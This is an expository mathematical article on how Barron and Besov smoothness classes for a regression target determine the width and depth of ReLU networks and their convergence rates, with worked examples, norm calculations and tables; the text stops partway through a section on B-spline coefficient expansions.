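# Barron and Besov smoothness classes, and the network width and depth they call for

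## Choosing a network's width and depth for a given number of samples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and fitting it means tuning them until its outputs come close to a set of examples. The network's size has to be chosen first. For the simplest kind of network, this means choosing a width, the number of computing units (neurons) in each layer, and a depth, the number of layers between input and output. Practitioners mostly find both by trial and error. Statisticians and approximation theorists try to derive them from the number of examples, but to do this they must assume something about the function behind the data. Much of their work assumes that the function belongs to a Barron class or a Besov class, named after the statistician Andrew Barron and the mathematician Oleg Besov.

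### The regression problem and the network

The usual setting is nonparametric regression. An unknown function f₀ takes d numbers between 0 and 1 (a point in the cube [0,1]^d) and returns one number. The data are n pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) with

Yᵢ = f₀(Xᵢ) + noise,

where the inputs Xᵢ are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the noise averages to zero. "Nonparametric" means that nobody assumes a formula for f₀ with a short list of unknown coefficients. The aim is an estimate f̂ with a small mean squared error on new inputs, that is, a small average of (f̂(X) − f₀(X))² over fresh draws of X. As Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk (2005), in *Optimal global rates of convergence for nonparametric regression with unbounded data*, recall, the average squared error in predicting Y itself equals this quantity plus the variance of the noise, which no method can remove.

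The estimate here is a fully connected ReLU network. ReLU is the function σ(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With L hidden layers of W neurons each, the network computes

h₀ = x,
h_k = σ(A_k h_(k−1) + b_k) for k = 1, …, L,
f(x) = a·h_L + c.

The weights are the matrices A_k and the vector a, and the biases are the vectors b_k and the number c. The function σ acts on each coordinate separately. Every such f is continuous and piecewise linear.

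For this architecture DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2021), in *Neural network approximation*, give the exact parameter count, which for a single output is

P = (d+1)W + W(W+1)(L−1) + (W+1).

Each neuron in the first hidden layer has d weights and a bias, and each later neuron, including the output, has W weights and a bias. The parameter count P is therefore about Wd for a shallow network (one hidden layer) and about W²L for a deep one. With d = 10 and W = 100, P is 1,201 for one hidden layer and 41,601 for five. Doubling the width roughly doubles P for a shallow network and quadruples it for a deep one.

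Least squares then picks the parameters that minimize the average of (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² over the n samples. Some theorems also require most weights to be zero, and there P counts only the nonzero ones. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, worked with such sparse networks. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, later obtained similar guarantees without requiring sparsity, which matters in practice because nobody knows beforehand which weights should be zero.

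### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of a fitted model into three parts:

- **Approximation error** is the distance from f₀ to the best network of the chosen size. It would remain even with unlimited data.
- **Estimation error** is the extra error that comes from picking the network on n noisy samples, where a network can look good by matching the noise.
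- **Optimisation error** is the extra error that comes from imperfect training, when the algorithm stops short of the exact least-squares solution.

Approximation error cannot rise as the network grows. A wider network can represent any function a narrower one can by setting the surplus weights to zero. A deeper network can do the same for a shallower one by passing the shallower network's values unchanged through the extra layers, since σ leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. Estimation error tends to rise as the network grows, because a richer set of functions offers more ways to fit the noise, but more samples reduce this error.

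Leave imperfect training aside for a moment and suppose, purely for illustration, that the approximation part of the squared error is 1/W and the estimation part is W/n. With n = 10,000 samples the sum behaves like this:

| Width W | 1/W | W/n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

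With n = 10,000 samples, the total error is smallest at width W = √n = 100. If the approximation error instead falls as 1/W², the best width for the same n drops to about 27 and the total error to about 0.004. Choosing the width therefore requires knowing both n and how fast the approximation error falls, which depends on f₀.

### Capacity

The estimation part needs a measure of how rich a class of functions is. The pseudo-dimension is a better measure than the number of parameters, which counts a parameter in a deep network the same as one in a shallow network even though the two are not equivalent. Given m inputs and a threshold at each, every function in the class lies above or below each threshold, so it produces one of 2^m possible patterns. The pseudo-dimension is the largest m for which some choice of inputs and thresholds lets the class produce all 2^m patterns. For straight lines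 on the real axis it is two, because a line can lie above or below two thresholds in all four ways, but with three thresholds at least one of the eight patterns is impossible.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the pseudo-dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters and L layers is at most a fixed constant times P·L·log P, and they constructed networks that nearly reach this bound. A deep network of width W has about W²L parameters, so its pseudo-dimension grows roughly like W²L². Depth increases the pseudo-dimension both by adding parameters and by increasing how much each one contributes. Parameters near the input contribute the most, because more layers act on what they produce.

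Schmidt-Hieber's bound on the mean squared error has all three sources of error in it. Up to constants, it is the sum of

- the squared approximation error, which he measures at the worst point of the cube,
- the gap between the average squared error that training reached on the sample and the smallest value that any network in the class could reach,
- P·log(n·P^L·d)/n.

The logarithm in the last term expands to L·log P plus log n and log d, so the term is essentially the capacity that Bartlett and colleagues found, divided by n. He also proved that the error is at least about the training gap minus that same capacity term, so no choice of W and L makes up for bad training. Most of the theory assumes that training finds the exact least-squares network. Suh and Cheng (2024), in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, call this a strong assumption, because the training objective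 is not convex and gradient methods have no general guarantee of finding its minimum.

### Why something must be assumed about the function

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on the cube as closely as one likes, if it is wide enough. His neurons used a smooth step instead of ReLU, and later authors extended the result to essentially every activation function that is not a polynomial. These universal approximation theorems don't give the width needed, which may be enormous for some functions. They also don't set networks apart, since polynomials, splines and wavelets are universal approximators too, as DeVore and colleagues point out.

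The same gap between convergence and a guaranteed rate appears as the number of samples n grows. Kohler and colleagues recall two classical facts. Some methods, such as nearest-neighbour averaging, have an error that goes to zero as n grows for any distribution of the data in which Y has finite variance. But no method has an error that goes to zero at a guaranteed speed for all distributions. For any n, there can be a function with so many tall, narrow bumps that most of them contain no sample, and the data then give no information about whether those bumps point up or down.

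So the theory restricts f₀ to a class, and a method's worst-case error is its largest expected error over that class. The minimax rate is the rate at which the smallest worst-case error of any method falls as n grows. If least squares over networks of a certain size attains this rate, no other method's worst-case error can fall at a faster rate, though the constant factor in the least-squares error may still be large.

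### Smoothness and the curse of dimensionality

The classical restriction is smoothness. A function has Hölder smoothness s = k + γ, with k a whole number and 0 < γ ≤ 1, if its partial derivatives of order k exist and change by at most C·‖x − z‖^γ between any two points x and z, for some constant C. Smoothness s = 1 limits how steep the function can be, and s = 2 limits how fast its slope can change. Sobolev smoothness s only requires the derivatives up to order s to have a finite average size, usually a finite mean square, so they may be large in places.

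For Hölder functions the minimax rate is

n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

a result that Kohler and colleagues trace to Charles Stone's work of 1982. The upper half of it needs no neural network. Take s = 1, cut the cube into K^d small cells of side 1/K, and predict in each cell the average of the Y values that landed there. Within a cell f₀ varies by about 1/K, which costs a squared error of K^(−2). Each cell holds about n/K^d samples, so the noise contributes about K^d/n. The two balance when K is of order n^(1/(2+d)), and the error is then of order n^(−2/(2+d)), as the formula has it.

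The lower bound uses a function with a bump of height K^(−s) on each of K^d cells, pointing up or down at random. This is about the tallest bump that smoothness s allows. When K is of order n^(1/(2s+d)), each cell has about n/K^d samples, which are too few to reliably reveal the sign of its bump through the noise. Any method therefore gets at least a fixed fraction of the signs wrong, so its squared error is at least of order K^(−2s) = n^(−2s/(2s+d)), the same rate as the upper bound.

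Because d appears in the exponent, cutting the mean squared error by a factor of ten takes 10^(1 + d/(2s)) times as many samples. With s = 2, that is about 32 times as many when d = 2, about 3,200 times when d = 10, and 10^26 times when d = 100. Suh and Cheng give the example of ImageNet, a standard image collection, where a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. In classical approximation, the number of parameters needed also grows exponentially with d. E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, note that an approximation with m parameters has an error of order m^(−s/d), so an error of 0.1 at s = 1 takes about 10^d parameters. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

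Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that fully connected ReLU networks of suitable size, fitted by near-exact least squares, attain the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for every smoothness s > 0 and every dimension d. Earlier proofs for general smoothness gave rates that were worse by powers of log n. Nagler's rate is the best any method can attain over Hölder functions, so better networks will not improve it. Older local-polynomial methods attain the same rate, and with d in the hundreds it is too slow to be useful. If networks do better than this on real high-dimensional data, real target functions must have some structure that Hölder smoothness leaves out.

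### The two families, and the notation

Barron classes contain functions that are weighted averages of neurons, or of waves, with a limited total weight. For one such class, with smoothness index s, Ma and Yang (2026) showed in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* that the minimax rate is n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)) up to logarithmic factors. This is faster than n^(−1/2) in every dimension. At d = 100 and s = 2, the rate is about n^(−0.51), compared with n^(−0.04) for Hölder functions. However, s measures different things in the two classes, and a Barron condition tends to demand more smoothness as d grows, so the faster rate comes partly from a stronger assumption.

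Besov classes extend the Hölder and Sobolev scales to include functions that are smooth in most places but have spikes or jumps in a few. The exponent in the convergence rate still depends on the dimension d, but networks can exploit the uneven roughness in ways that many classical methods cannot.

Papers on both families use clashing letters. Bartlett and colleagues, for instance, write W for the number of parameters, and Nagler writes N for the width. A single set avoids the confusion:

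| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of samples |
| d | input dimension |
| W | width, the number of neurons in the widest hidden layer |
| L | depth, the number of hidden layers (L = 1 is a shallow network, which some papers call two-layer) |
| P | number of parameters, or of nonzero parameters in a sparse network |
| s | smoothness index of the class in question |
| f₀ | the unknown target function |

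## What the Barron condition says and how to check it

Two definitions are named after Barron. The original, from 1993, treats a function as a sum of waves and limits its high-frequency content. Most current work on ReLU networks instead treats a function as an average of neurons and limits their weights. The two definitions are not equivalent, but a stronger form of the wave condition implies the neuron condition, so the easiest check is often to verify that stronger form.

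### Barron's condition on the Fourier transform

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered functions on the whole of R^d with a Fourier representation

f(x) = ∫ f̂(ω) e^(iω·x) dω.

Each frequency vector ω contributes a wave that runs in the direction of ω and oscillates faster the longer ω is. The size of the Fourier transform, |f̂(ω)|, is the wave's amplitude. Barron's measure of complexity is the Fourier moment

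C_f = ∫ ‖ω‖ |f̂(ω)| dω,

where ‖ω‖ is the Euclidean length, and his condition is that C_f is finite. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, describes it as the first absolute moment of the Fourier magnitude distribution.

A wave of amplitude A and frequency ω has a maximum slope of A‖ω‖, so C_f adds up the maximum slopes of all the waves in f. The gradient of f has the Fourier transform iω f̂(ω), and C_f is the integral of its magnitude. If C_f is finite, this transform is integrable, so f has a continuous gradient whose length never exceeds C_f. A function with a continuous, bounded gradient can still have infinite C_f, because steep waves can mostly cancel in f while C_f includes the full slope of each.

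No ordinary smoothness condition is equivalent to the Barron condition. Bounded first derivatives are necessary but not sufficient. A function does satisfy the condition if its derivatives of every order up to ⌊d/2⌋ + 2 are square-integrable, though some functions satisfy it without this. That order is 7 when d = 10 and 52 when d = 100, and in this sense the Barron condition tends to demand more smoothness as d grows.

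Data usually lie in a bounded set such as the cube, so f must be extended to the rest of space before it has a Fourier transform. Any extension is allowed, and the value of C_f depends on the extension. For example, a linear function u·x has no finite C_f on all of R^d, but Barron extends it from a bounded set so that it levels off far away, and C_f can then be as close to ‖u‖ as one likes. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, give the current form of the definition. The spectral Barron space of order s contains the functions for which (1 + ‖ω‖)^s |f̂(ω)| has a finite integral for some extension, and the norm is the smallest such integral over all extensions. Order 1 is essentially Barron's original condition.

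### The definition by neurons

A finite C_f requires a continuous gradient. ReLU networks have kinks unless they are linear, so the condition excludes every nonlinear one, even though a class meant to describe what shallow networks do well should contain those networks. *Representation Formulas and Pointwise Properties for Barron Functions* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2021) gives the example of the hat function max(1 − |x|, 0), which three neurons represent exactly. The hat function's Fourier transform shrinks only like 1/ω², too slowly for C_f to be finite.

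E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, start from the network instead. They take functions on the cube [0,1]^d of the form

f(x) = ∫ a σ(b·x + c) ρ(da, db, dc),

where ρ is a probability distribution over neurons, each with incoming weights b, bias c and outgoing weight a. A shallow network of width W is the case in which ρ gives probability 1/W to each of W neurons. The Barron norm ‖f‖_B is the smallest possible average, over ρ, of

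|a| (‖b‖₁ + |c|),

where ‖b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of b. The Barron space contains the continuous functions for which this norm is finite. On the cube a neuron's output is never larger than |a|(‖b‖₁ + |c|), so the norm limits how much the neurons contribute on average. For a finite network, the same average taken over its actual neurons is its path norm, which anyone can compute from the weights. The Barron norm of the network's function is at most the path norm.

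The word "smallest" is needed because many distributions produce the same function. For example, adding two neurons that are identical except for opposite outgoing weights leaves f unchanged but increases the average. E and Wojtowytsch also point out that x₁² + x₂² on the unit disc can be written as an average of neurons aligned with the two axes, aligned with any rotated pair of axes, or spread evenly over all directions.

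### Why the exponent does not matter

One could just as well average the square of |a|(‖b‖₁ + |c|) and take the root, or use its largest value. E and colleagues define a norm for every exponent p between 1 and infinity:

(average of [|a|(‖b‖₁ + |c|)]^p)^(1/p), with the smallest value over ρ as before.

A larger p penalizes an uneven distribution more heavily, so one generally expects the norm to grow with p. For ReLU, however, all these norms are equal.

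The Barron norm is the same for every p because σ(λt) = λσ(t) for every λ > 0. Dividing b and c by ‖b‖₁ + |c| and multiplying a by the same number leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so we can assume that ‖b‖₁ + |c| = 1 and that only a varies in size. Suppose two neurons are equally likely and have outgoing weights 1 and 9. The function is 0.5σ₁ + 4.5σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the neurons' outputs before the outgoing weights. The average weight is 5, the root mean square is 6.4 and the maximum is 9. We get the same function if we draw σ₁ with probability 0.1 and σ₂ with probability 0.9, and give both the weight 5. The average, root mean square and maximum are then all 5. Any distribution can be changed in this way to make the weights equal in size without changing their average size, so the smallest value over all distributions that give the function is the same for every p.

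The argument fails for activation functions that don't scale like this, such as sigmoid and tanh. For these, E and colleagues add 1 to the bracket, giving |a|(‖b‖₁ + |c| + 1), and the spaces for different p are then no longer equal. Lu and Zhang replace the bracket with a function of ‖b‖₁ + |c| that grows at least as fast as the activation function.

### Other descriptions of the same space

Several groups arrived at this space independently, and the literature uses its names almost interchangeably.

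*Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (DeVore, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) defines the **variation space** as the set of all limits of finite networks in which every neuron's incoming weight vector has Euclidean length 1 and the absolute values of the outgoing weights sum to at most some fixed M. The smallest such M is the norm. Francis Bach's **F₁ space** consists of functions f(x) = ∫ σ(b·x + c) dμ(b, c), where μ assigns positive and negative weight to the possible neurons, and the norm is the total absolute weight. E and colleagues note that for ReLU this is the Barron space with the same norm. For other activation functions the two differ, because the F₁ norm ignores the size of a neuron's incoming weights.

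**Radon-domain bounded variation** describes the variation space without using neurons. The Radon transform of a function gives its integrals over all hyperplanes. A function belongs to the variation space exactly when it has an extension to R^d whose Radon transform satisfies a certain smoothness condition. For ReLU, this space is written BV² and is the variation space with an equivalent norm. DeVore and colleagues recount that if one fits n data points while penalizing the BV² measure of roughness, some best solution is a shallow ReLU network with at most n neurons.

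"Equivalent" here means equal up to constant factors that may depend on d. Measuring b by ‖b‖₁ or by its Euclidean length can change the norm by a factor of up to √d. For example, a neuron whose input is x₁ + … + x_d has ‖b‖₁ = d but Euclidean length √d. Comparing how the norms in two papers grow with d therefore requires checking which measure each paper uses.

E and colleagues also connect the space to kernel methods. Fix a distribution π for the incoming weights and biases, and let only the outgoing weight a(b, c) vary. The functions one gets, with a(b, c)² having a finite average under π, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of the kernel

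k_π(x, x′) = average over π of σ(b·x + c) σ(b·x′ + c).

This is the space that a kernel method with that kernel searches. The Barron space is the union of these spaces over all π. The proof can use the norm with p = 2 because the choice of exponent doesn't matter. Every Barron function therefore lies in the space of some kernel method, but the right π depends on the function, and a kernel method's kernel is fixed before any data is used. Training the incoming weights of a network amounts to adjusting π.

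### How the two definitions fit together

Waves and neurons meet in a formula from calculus. For a twice-differentiable function g on [0,1],

g(t) = g(0) + g′(0) t + ∫₀¹ g″(u) σ(t − u) du.

The integral is an average of ReLU neurons with kinks at the points u, each weighted by the second derivative there. A wave with frequency ω varies only along ω, and its second derivative in that direction grows like the square of the frequency. Building the wave from ReLU neurons therefore takes a total weight of order ‖ω‖₁² per unit of amplitude. Barron studied sigmoid networks, whose neurons behave like steps. The weight on a step is the first derivative, so his condition has ‖ω‖ rather than ‖ω‖².

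Adding up all the waves gives the link. Let γ(f) be the integral of ‖ω‖₁² |f̂(ω)|, with the smallest value over extensions. E and colleagues state that

‖f‖_B ≤ 2γ(f) + 2‖∇f(0)‖₁ + 2|f(0)|.

A function with a finite second Fourier moment is in the Barron space, and E and Wojtowytsch recall that 2 is the lowest power that works. But a function in the Barron space need not have a finite second Fourier moment. DeVore and colleagues note that the variation space is strictly larger than the spectral Barron space of order 2. For example, any neuron whose kink crosses the domain is in the variation space but not in the spectral Barron space.

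### Limits of shallow networks

Cybenko showed that every continuous function is a limit of shallow networks, but bounding the networks' weights restricts the possible limits. By the inverse theorem of E and colleagues, if a sequence of shallow networks of any width, all with path norm at most Q, converges at every point of the cube to a continuous function f, then f is a Barron function with ‖f‖_B ≤ Q.

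E and Wojtowytsch give a short proof. Rescaling every neuron so that (b, c) has length 1 turns each network into a distribution of positive and negative weight over a sphere, with a total of at most Q. Because a sphere is closed and bounded, some subsequence of these distributions converges to a limiting distribution, also with a total of at most Q. Because σ is continuous, the networks' outputs converge along this subsequence to the function that the limiting distribution represents, which must be f.

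A function outside the Barron space can therefore be approximated by shallow networks only if their path norms grow without limit. E and Wojtowytsch explain that this is bad for learning because a network with huge weights and moderate outputs relies on large terms cancelling each other. Training makes them cancel at the data points, but nothing ensures that they cancel in between. Conversely, every Barron function is a limit of networks with path norm at most 2‖f‖_B, and the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/W.

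### Checking a function

Barron lists rules that give C_f for many functions without an integral over d dimensions:

| Function | Fourier moment |
|---|---|
| f(x + v), a shifted copy | C_f |
| f(tx) with t > 0, a rescaled copy | t·C_f |
| f₁ + f₂ | at most C_f₁ + C_f₂ |
| g(u·x) with ‖u‖ = 1 | C_g, whatever d is |
| a smooth positive definite function | at most √(−f(0)·Δf(0)) |

The second-to-last row covers functions that vary in only one direction, such as a smooth sigmoid neuron. In the last row, Δf(0) is the sum of the d second derivatives at the origin, and "positive definite" means that f̂ is never negative, so all the waves peak together at the origin.

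The Gaussian f(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2) has Fourier transform (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖ω‖²/2), which is the probability density of a standard Gaussian vector. C_f is therefore the mean length of such a vector. It is about 0.80 for d = 1, 3.08 for d = 10 and 9.98 for d = 100, just under Barron's bound of √d. By the rescaling rule, halving the width of the Gaussian doubles C_f.

The bound on the Barron norm is much looser here. The second moment γ(f) is the mean of (|Z₁| + … + |Z_d|)² for independent standard Gaussians, which is d + d(d−1)·2/π, or about 6,400 at d = 100. The inequality then gives an upper bound on ‖f‖_B of about 12,800. The slope gives a lower bound. A Barron function changes by at most ‖f‖_B times the largest change in any single coordinate, so ‖f‖_B is at least the largest value of ‖∇f‖₁, which for this Gaussian is √(d/e), or about 6.

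**A single neuron.** By definition, σ(b·x + c) has Barron norm at most ‖b‖₁ + |c|. For example, σ((x₁ + … + x_d)/d − 1/2), which is positive when the mean of the inputs exceeds one half, has norm at most 1.5 in every dimension. No extension of it from the cube has a finite C_f, because its kink runs through the middle of the cube.

**A sum of functions of one coordinate.** Let f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). The calculus formula above writes each term as an average of neurons, and a neuron with its kink at u has ‖b‖₁ + |c| = 1 + u. So each term adds at most

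|g(0)| + |g′(0)| + ∫₀¹ |g″(u)| (1 + u) du

to the Barron norm. E and Wojtowytsch show that in one dimension |g(0)| + |g′(0)| + ∫|g″| is equivalent to the Barron norm. Kinks are allowed, and each counts by the size of its jump in slope. The norm of the sum grows at most in proportion to d, provided the terms are all of similar roughness.

For f(x) = x₁² + … + x_d², each term g(xᵢ) = xᵢ² has g(0) = g′(0) = 0 and g″ = 2, so it adds at most 3 to the norm, and ‖f‖_B ≤ 3d. At the corner (1, …, 1), ‖∇f‖₁ = 2d, so ‖f‖_B ≥ 2d. The two bounds are within a factor of 1.5 of each other, and the norm grows in proportion to d.

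### When the norm grows with the dimension

A finite C_f is a weak guarantee if it is very large, because the width that Barron's theorem calls for is proportional to C_f². Barron warns that C_f is often exponentially large in d because it is an integral over d dimensions. Having enough derivatives makes C_f finite, but the resulting bound still involves a sum of exponentially many terms, one for each partial derivative of the highest order.

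Barron warns specifically about radial functions, which depend on x only through ‖x‖. Their Fourier transforms are also radial, so in polar coordinates C_f becomes a one-dimensional integral of r^d times the size of the transform at radius r. The factor r^d suggests that C_f is typically exponentially large, though Barron names the Gaussian as an exception. E and Wojtowytsch show that the Barron norm is also moderate for some other radial functions. With b measured by its Euclidean length, the norm is of order √d for ‖x‖ and at most of order √d for 1/√(‖x‖² + 1).

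Barron's rule for products leads to the same trouble, though he gives no such warning there. Call the integral of |f̂| the total amplitude of f. Multiplying two functions multiplies the bounds on their total amplitudes. The function h(t) = t·exp((1 − t²)/2) has a total amplitude of about 1.32, but it stays between −1 and 1 because its waves partly cancel. The product h(x₁)·h(x₂)·…·h(x_d) also stays between −1 and 1, but its total amplitude is about 1.32^d. At d = 100, its C_f on the whole of R^d is about 10^13. The Gaussian is also a product of d one-dimensional functions, but each factor has a total amplitude of exactly 1, so the product does too.

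C_f can also be a poor guide to how hard a function is for a network. A single step neuron can compute the majority vote of d binary inputs. But the sum of the absolute values of majority's Fourier coefficients on the binary cube is not bounded by any polynomial in d, so the simple estimate of its Fourier moment gives no polynomial bound. In contrast, Barron bounds the moment by 2πd(d + 1) for comparing two d-bit integers and by πdT for a binary decision tree with T nodes.

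### The sum of squares as a test case

Even a Barron norm that grows only in proportion to d can cause difficulty. Zhang, Zepeda-Núñez and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the mapping x ↦ ∑_{i=1}^d x_i^2*, tested the sum of squares on [−1,1]^d. They divided the target by d, which reduces its Barron norm to a constant. The theory then bounds the gap between training and test error by a constant times √(ln d / n), where n is the number of training samples. This suggests that n need only grow like ln d.

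The scaled target must be learned to high accuracy, because the mean of d squares is close to 1/3 when d is large, and a constant prediction of 1/3 already has a squared error of only 0.09/d. Estimating the original sum to a squared error of ε requires estimating the scaled target to a squared error of ε/d². Setting √(1/n) equal to ε/d² gives n of order d⁴/ε², up to logarithms, and the corresponding width is of order d²/ε. Both grow polynomially in d, so there is no curse of dimensionality in the strict sense, but doubling d multiplies the number of samples by 16.

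Zhang and colleagues then trained fully connected ReLU networks for d from 4 to 60. They used two hidden layers of 50d neurons each, where the theory has one. With 100,000 samples and no penalty on the weights, only early stopping, the test error on the original scale grew like d^3.6 and the path norm like d^1.1. With a penalty on the path norm, the path norm stayed flat and the error grew like d^2.1. They combined such fits with the measured decrease of the error in n to estimate how many samples a fixed accuracy needs:

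| Method | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Theory, with a path-norm penalty | d⁴ |
| Training with early stopping only | about d^4.5 |
| Training with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights | about d^2.5 |

These exponents are rough, as Zhang and colleagues say, because they rest on the assumption that the error is a power of d divided by a power of n. The worst-case theory was too pessimistic for training with a penalty and slightly too optimistic for training without one, where its guarantee doesn't apply.

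They also trained a network that applies one small subnetwork, with shared weights, to each coordinate and adds up the results. On the same data, its test error was orders of magnitude lower. A fully connected network can represent the same function, but training didn't find that solution. When they copied the trained weights into a fully connected network with d = 20 and 1,000 samples and kept training, the test error was far lower than from a random start, but still higher than the smaller network's. The target's Barron norm is the same in all these runs, so it cannot explain why a network whose structure matches the target does better.

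## What the Besov condition says and how to check it

A Barron condition describes a function as a sum of waves or neurons that stretch across the domain, whereas a Besov condition is local and limits how much the function changes over short distances. Besov introduced local conditions of this kind in 1959.

### Differences and the modulus of smoothness

Shift a function f by a small vector h and subtract the original:

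Δ_h f(x) = f(x + h) − f(x).

Doing the same to Δ_h f gives the second difference, f(x + 2h) − 2f(x + h) + f(x), and taking differences r times in total gives the r-th difference Δ_h^r f. Where a shifted point would fall outside the cube [0,1]^d, the difference is zero by convention. If f has r bounded derivatives, its r-th difference is of order ‖h‖^r, but differences are also defined for functions with no derivatives. For f(x) = x² in one dimension, the first difference is 2xh + h², the second is 2h² and the third is zero.

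The L^p norm measures the size of a difference over the whole cube:

‖g‖_p = (∫ |g(x)|^p dx)^(1/p).

For p = 1 this is the plain average of |g|, because the cube has volume 1. A larger p gives more weight to the places where |g| is large, and for p = ∞ only the largest value counts. The modulus of smoothness is the largest L^p size over all shifts of length at most t:

ω_r(f, t)_p = sup over ‖h‖ ≤ t of ‖Δ_h^r f‖_p.

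### The Besov norm

In the simplest case, q = ∞, a function has Besov smoothness s in L^p if

ω_r(f, t)_p ≤ M·t^s for all t > 0,

where r is a whole number larger than s. For finite q, the condition is that

|f| = ( ∫₀¹ [t^(−s) ω_r(f, t)_p]^q dt/t )^(1/q)

is finite. The Besov norm adds ‖f‖_p to this quantity, or to the smallest M when q = ∞. The space B^s_{p,q} contains all functions with a finite norm, and a Besov class in a theorem usually means the functions whose norm is at most some fixed number.

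The difference must have order r > s. For p ≥ 1, a first difference cannot shrink faster than t unless f is constant, so with r = 1 no non-constant function could have smoothness above 1. Any r > s gives an equivalent norm, as stated in *Constrained Kolmogorov widths* (2026).

The three indices do different jobs:

- **s** is the rate at which the changes in f shrink as the shift gets shorter.
- **p** sets how to average those changes over the cube. A small p tolerates large changes in a few places.
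- **q** matters only in borderline cases. If the modulus is of order t^s/log(1/t) for small t, the integral is finite for q > 1 and infinite for q ≤ 1.

The space shrinks as q shrinks, but DeVore and colleagues note that a function with smoothness s also has every smaller smoothness, whichever q is used for each. Approximation theorems often take q = ∞, which gives the largest space, because an upper bound proved there holds for every other q. Some theorems also allow p and q below 1, where the norm obeys the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor.

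### A jump, worked through

Let f be 0 on [0, 1/3) and 1 on [1/3, 1]. For a small shift h > 0, the difference f(x + h) − f(x) equals 1 when x lies within h to the left of 1/3, and 0 everywhere else. So

‖Δ_h f‖_p = (1^p · h)^(1/p) = h^(1/p),

and ω₁(f, t)_p = t^(1/p). In L² the modulus is t^(1/2), so the jump has smoothness 1/2. In L¹ the modulus is t, which suggests smoothness 1, but s = 1 requires second differences. The second difference is 1 on an interval of length h and −1 on the neighbouring interval of length h, so its norm is (2h)^(1/p), of the same order as before. The jump therefore does have smoothness 1 in L¹. In L^∞ the modulus is 1 for every t, and the jump has no positive smoothness at all.

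When s = 1/p, whether the jump belongs to the Besov space depends on q. The factor t^(−s) ω_r(f, t)_p is then constant, and the integral of a constant against dt/t diverges at zero, so the jump is in B^(1/p)_{p,∞} but not in B^(1/p)_{p,q} for any finite q. *Optimal stability of regularized spectral differentiation in Sobolev spaces* (2026) gives a short proof of the same threshold for Sobolev spaces of fractional order, showing that the function equal to 1 on [0,1] and 0 elsewhere on the line has smoothness s in L^p exactly when s < 1/p.

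A Brownian path, the random curve of a constantly jostled particle, typically changes by about √h over a distance h everywhere along its length, so ‖Δ_h f‖_p is of order √h for every finite p. It therefore has smoothness 1/2 in both L¹ and L². The jump also has smoothness 1/2 in L², but it has smoothness 1 in L¹.

The same calculation works for other isolated rough points. If f behaves like |x − x₀|^a near one point and is smooth elsewhere, its changes are of order h^a on a stretch of length about h, and its smoothness in L^p is a + 1/p:

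| Function on [0,1] | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| jump (a = 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| √x (a = 1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| kink, \|x − 1/3\| (a = 1) | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Brownian path | 1/2, up to a logarithm | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Where Hölder, Sobolev and bounded variation fit

The classical smoothness classes are special cases of Besov spaces, or lie between two of them. Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of Deep ReLU Network for Learning in Besov and Mixed Smooth Besov Spaces*, and Yang and Fan (2026), in *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, list most of these relations:

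| Classical class | Besov description |
|---|---|
| Hölder, s not a whole number | equal to B^s_{∞,∞} |
| Lipschitz (Hölder with s = 1) | slightly smaller than B^1_{∞,∞} |
| Sobolev of whole order s in L² | equal to B^s_{2,2} |
| Sobolev in L^p, s not a whole number | equal to B^s_{p,p} |
| Sobolev of whole order s in L^p | between B^s_{p,1} and B^s_{p,∞} |
| bounded variation on [0,1] | between B^1_{1,1} and B^1_{1,∞} |

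The Lipschitz class is smaller than B^1_{∞,∞} because the Besov condition for s = 1 limits second differences, not slopes. For example, x·ln x on [0,1] has an infinite slope at zero, but its second differences with step h never exceed 2h·ln 2.

A function has bounded variation if the total distance it moves up and down is finite. Shifting such a function by h changes it in L¹ by at most h times that total, so it lies in B^1_{1,∞}. Suzuki illustrates that Besov spaces allow jumps with the fact that B^1_{1,1} lies inside the bounded-variation class. But a function with a jump is not in B^1_{1,1}, because the integral diverges. When s = p = 1, a function with a jump needs q = ∞.

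### The same condition in terms of coefficients

A B-spline M is a smooth bump made of polynomial pieces, equal to zero outside a short interval or, in d dimensions, a small box. The copies M(2^k x − j) have the same height and a width of about 2^(−k), and the index j moves them along a grid. DeVore and colleagues and Suzuki both start from an expansion of f in these bumps,

f(x) = Σ_k Σ_j α_{k,j} M(2^k x − j),

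which has about 2^(kd) coefficients at level k. Define the p-average of the coefficients at level k as

A_k = ( 2^(−kd) Σ_j |α_{k,j}|^p )^(1/p).

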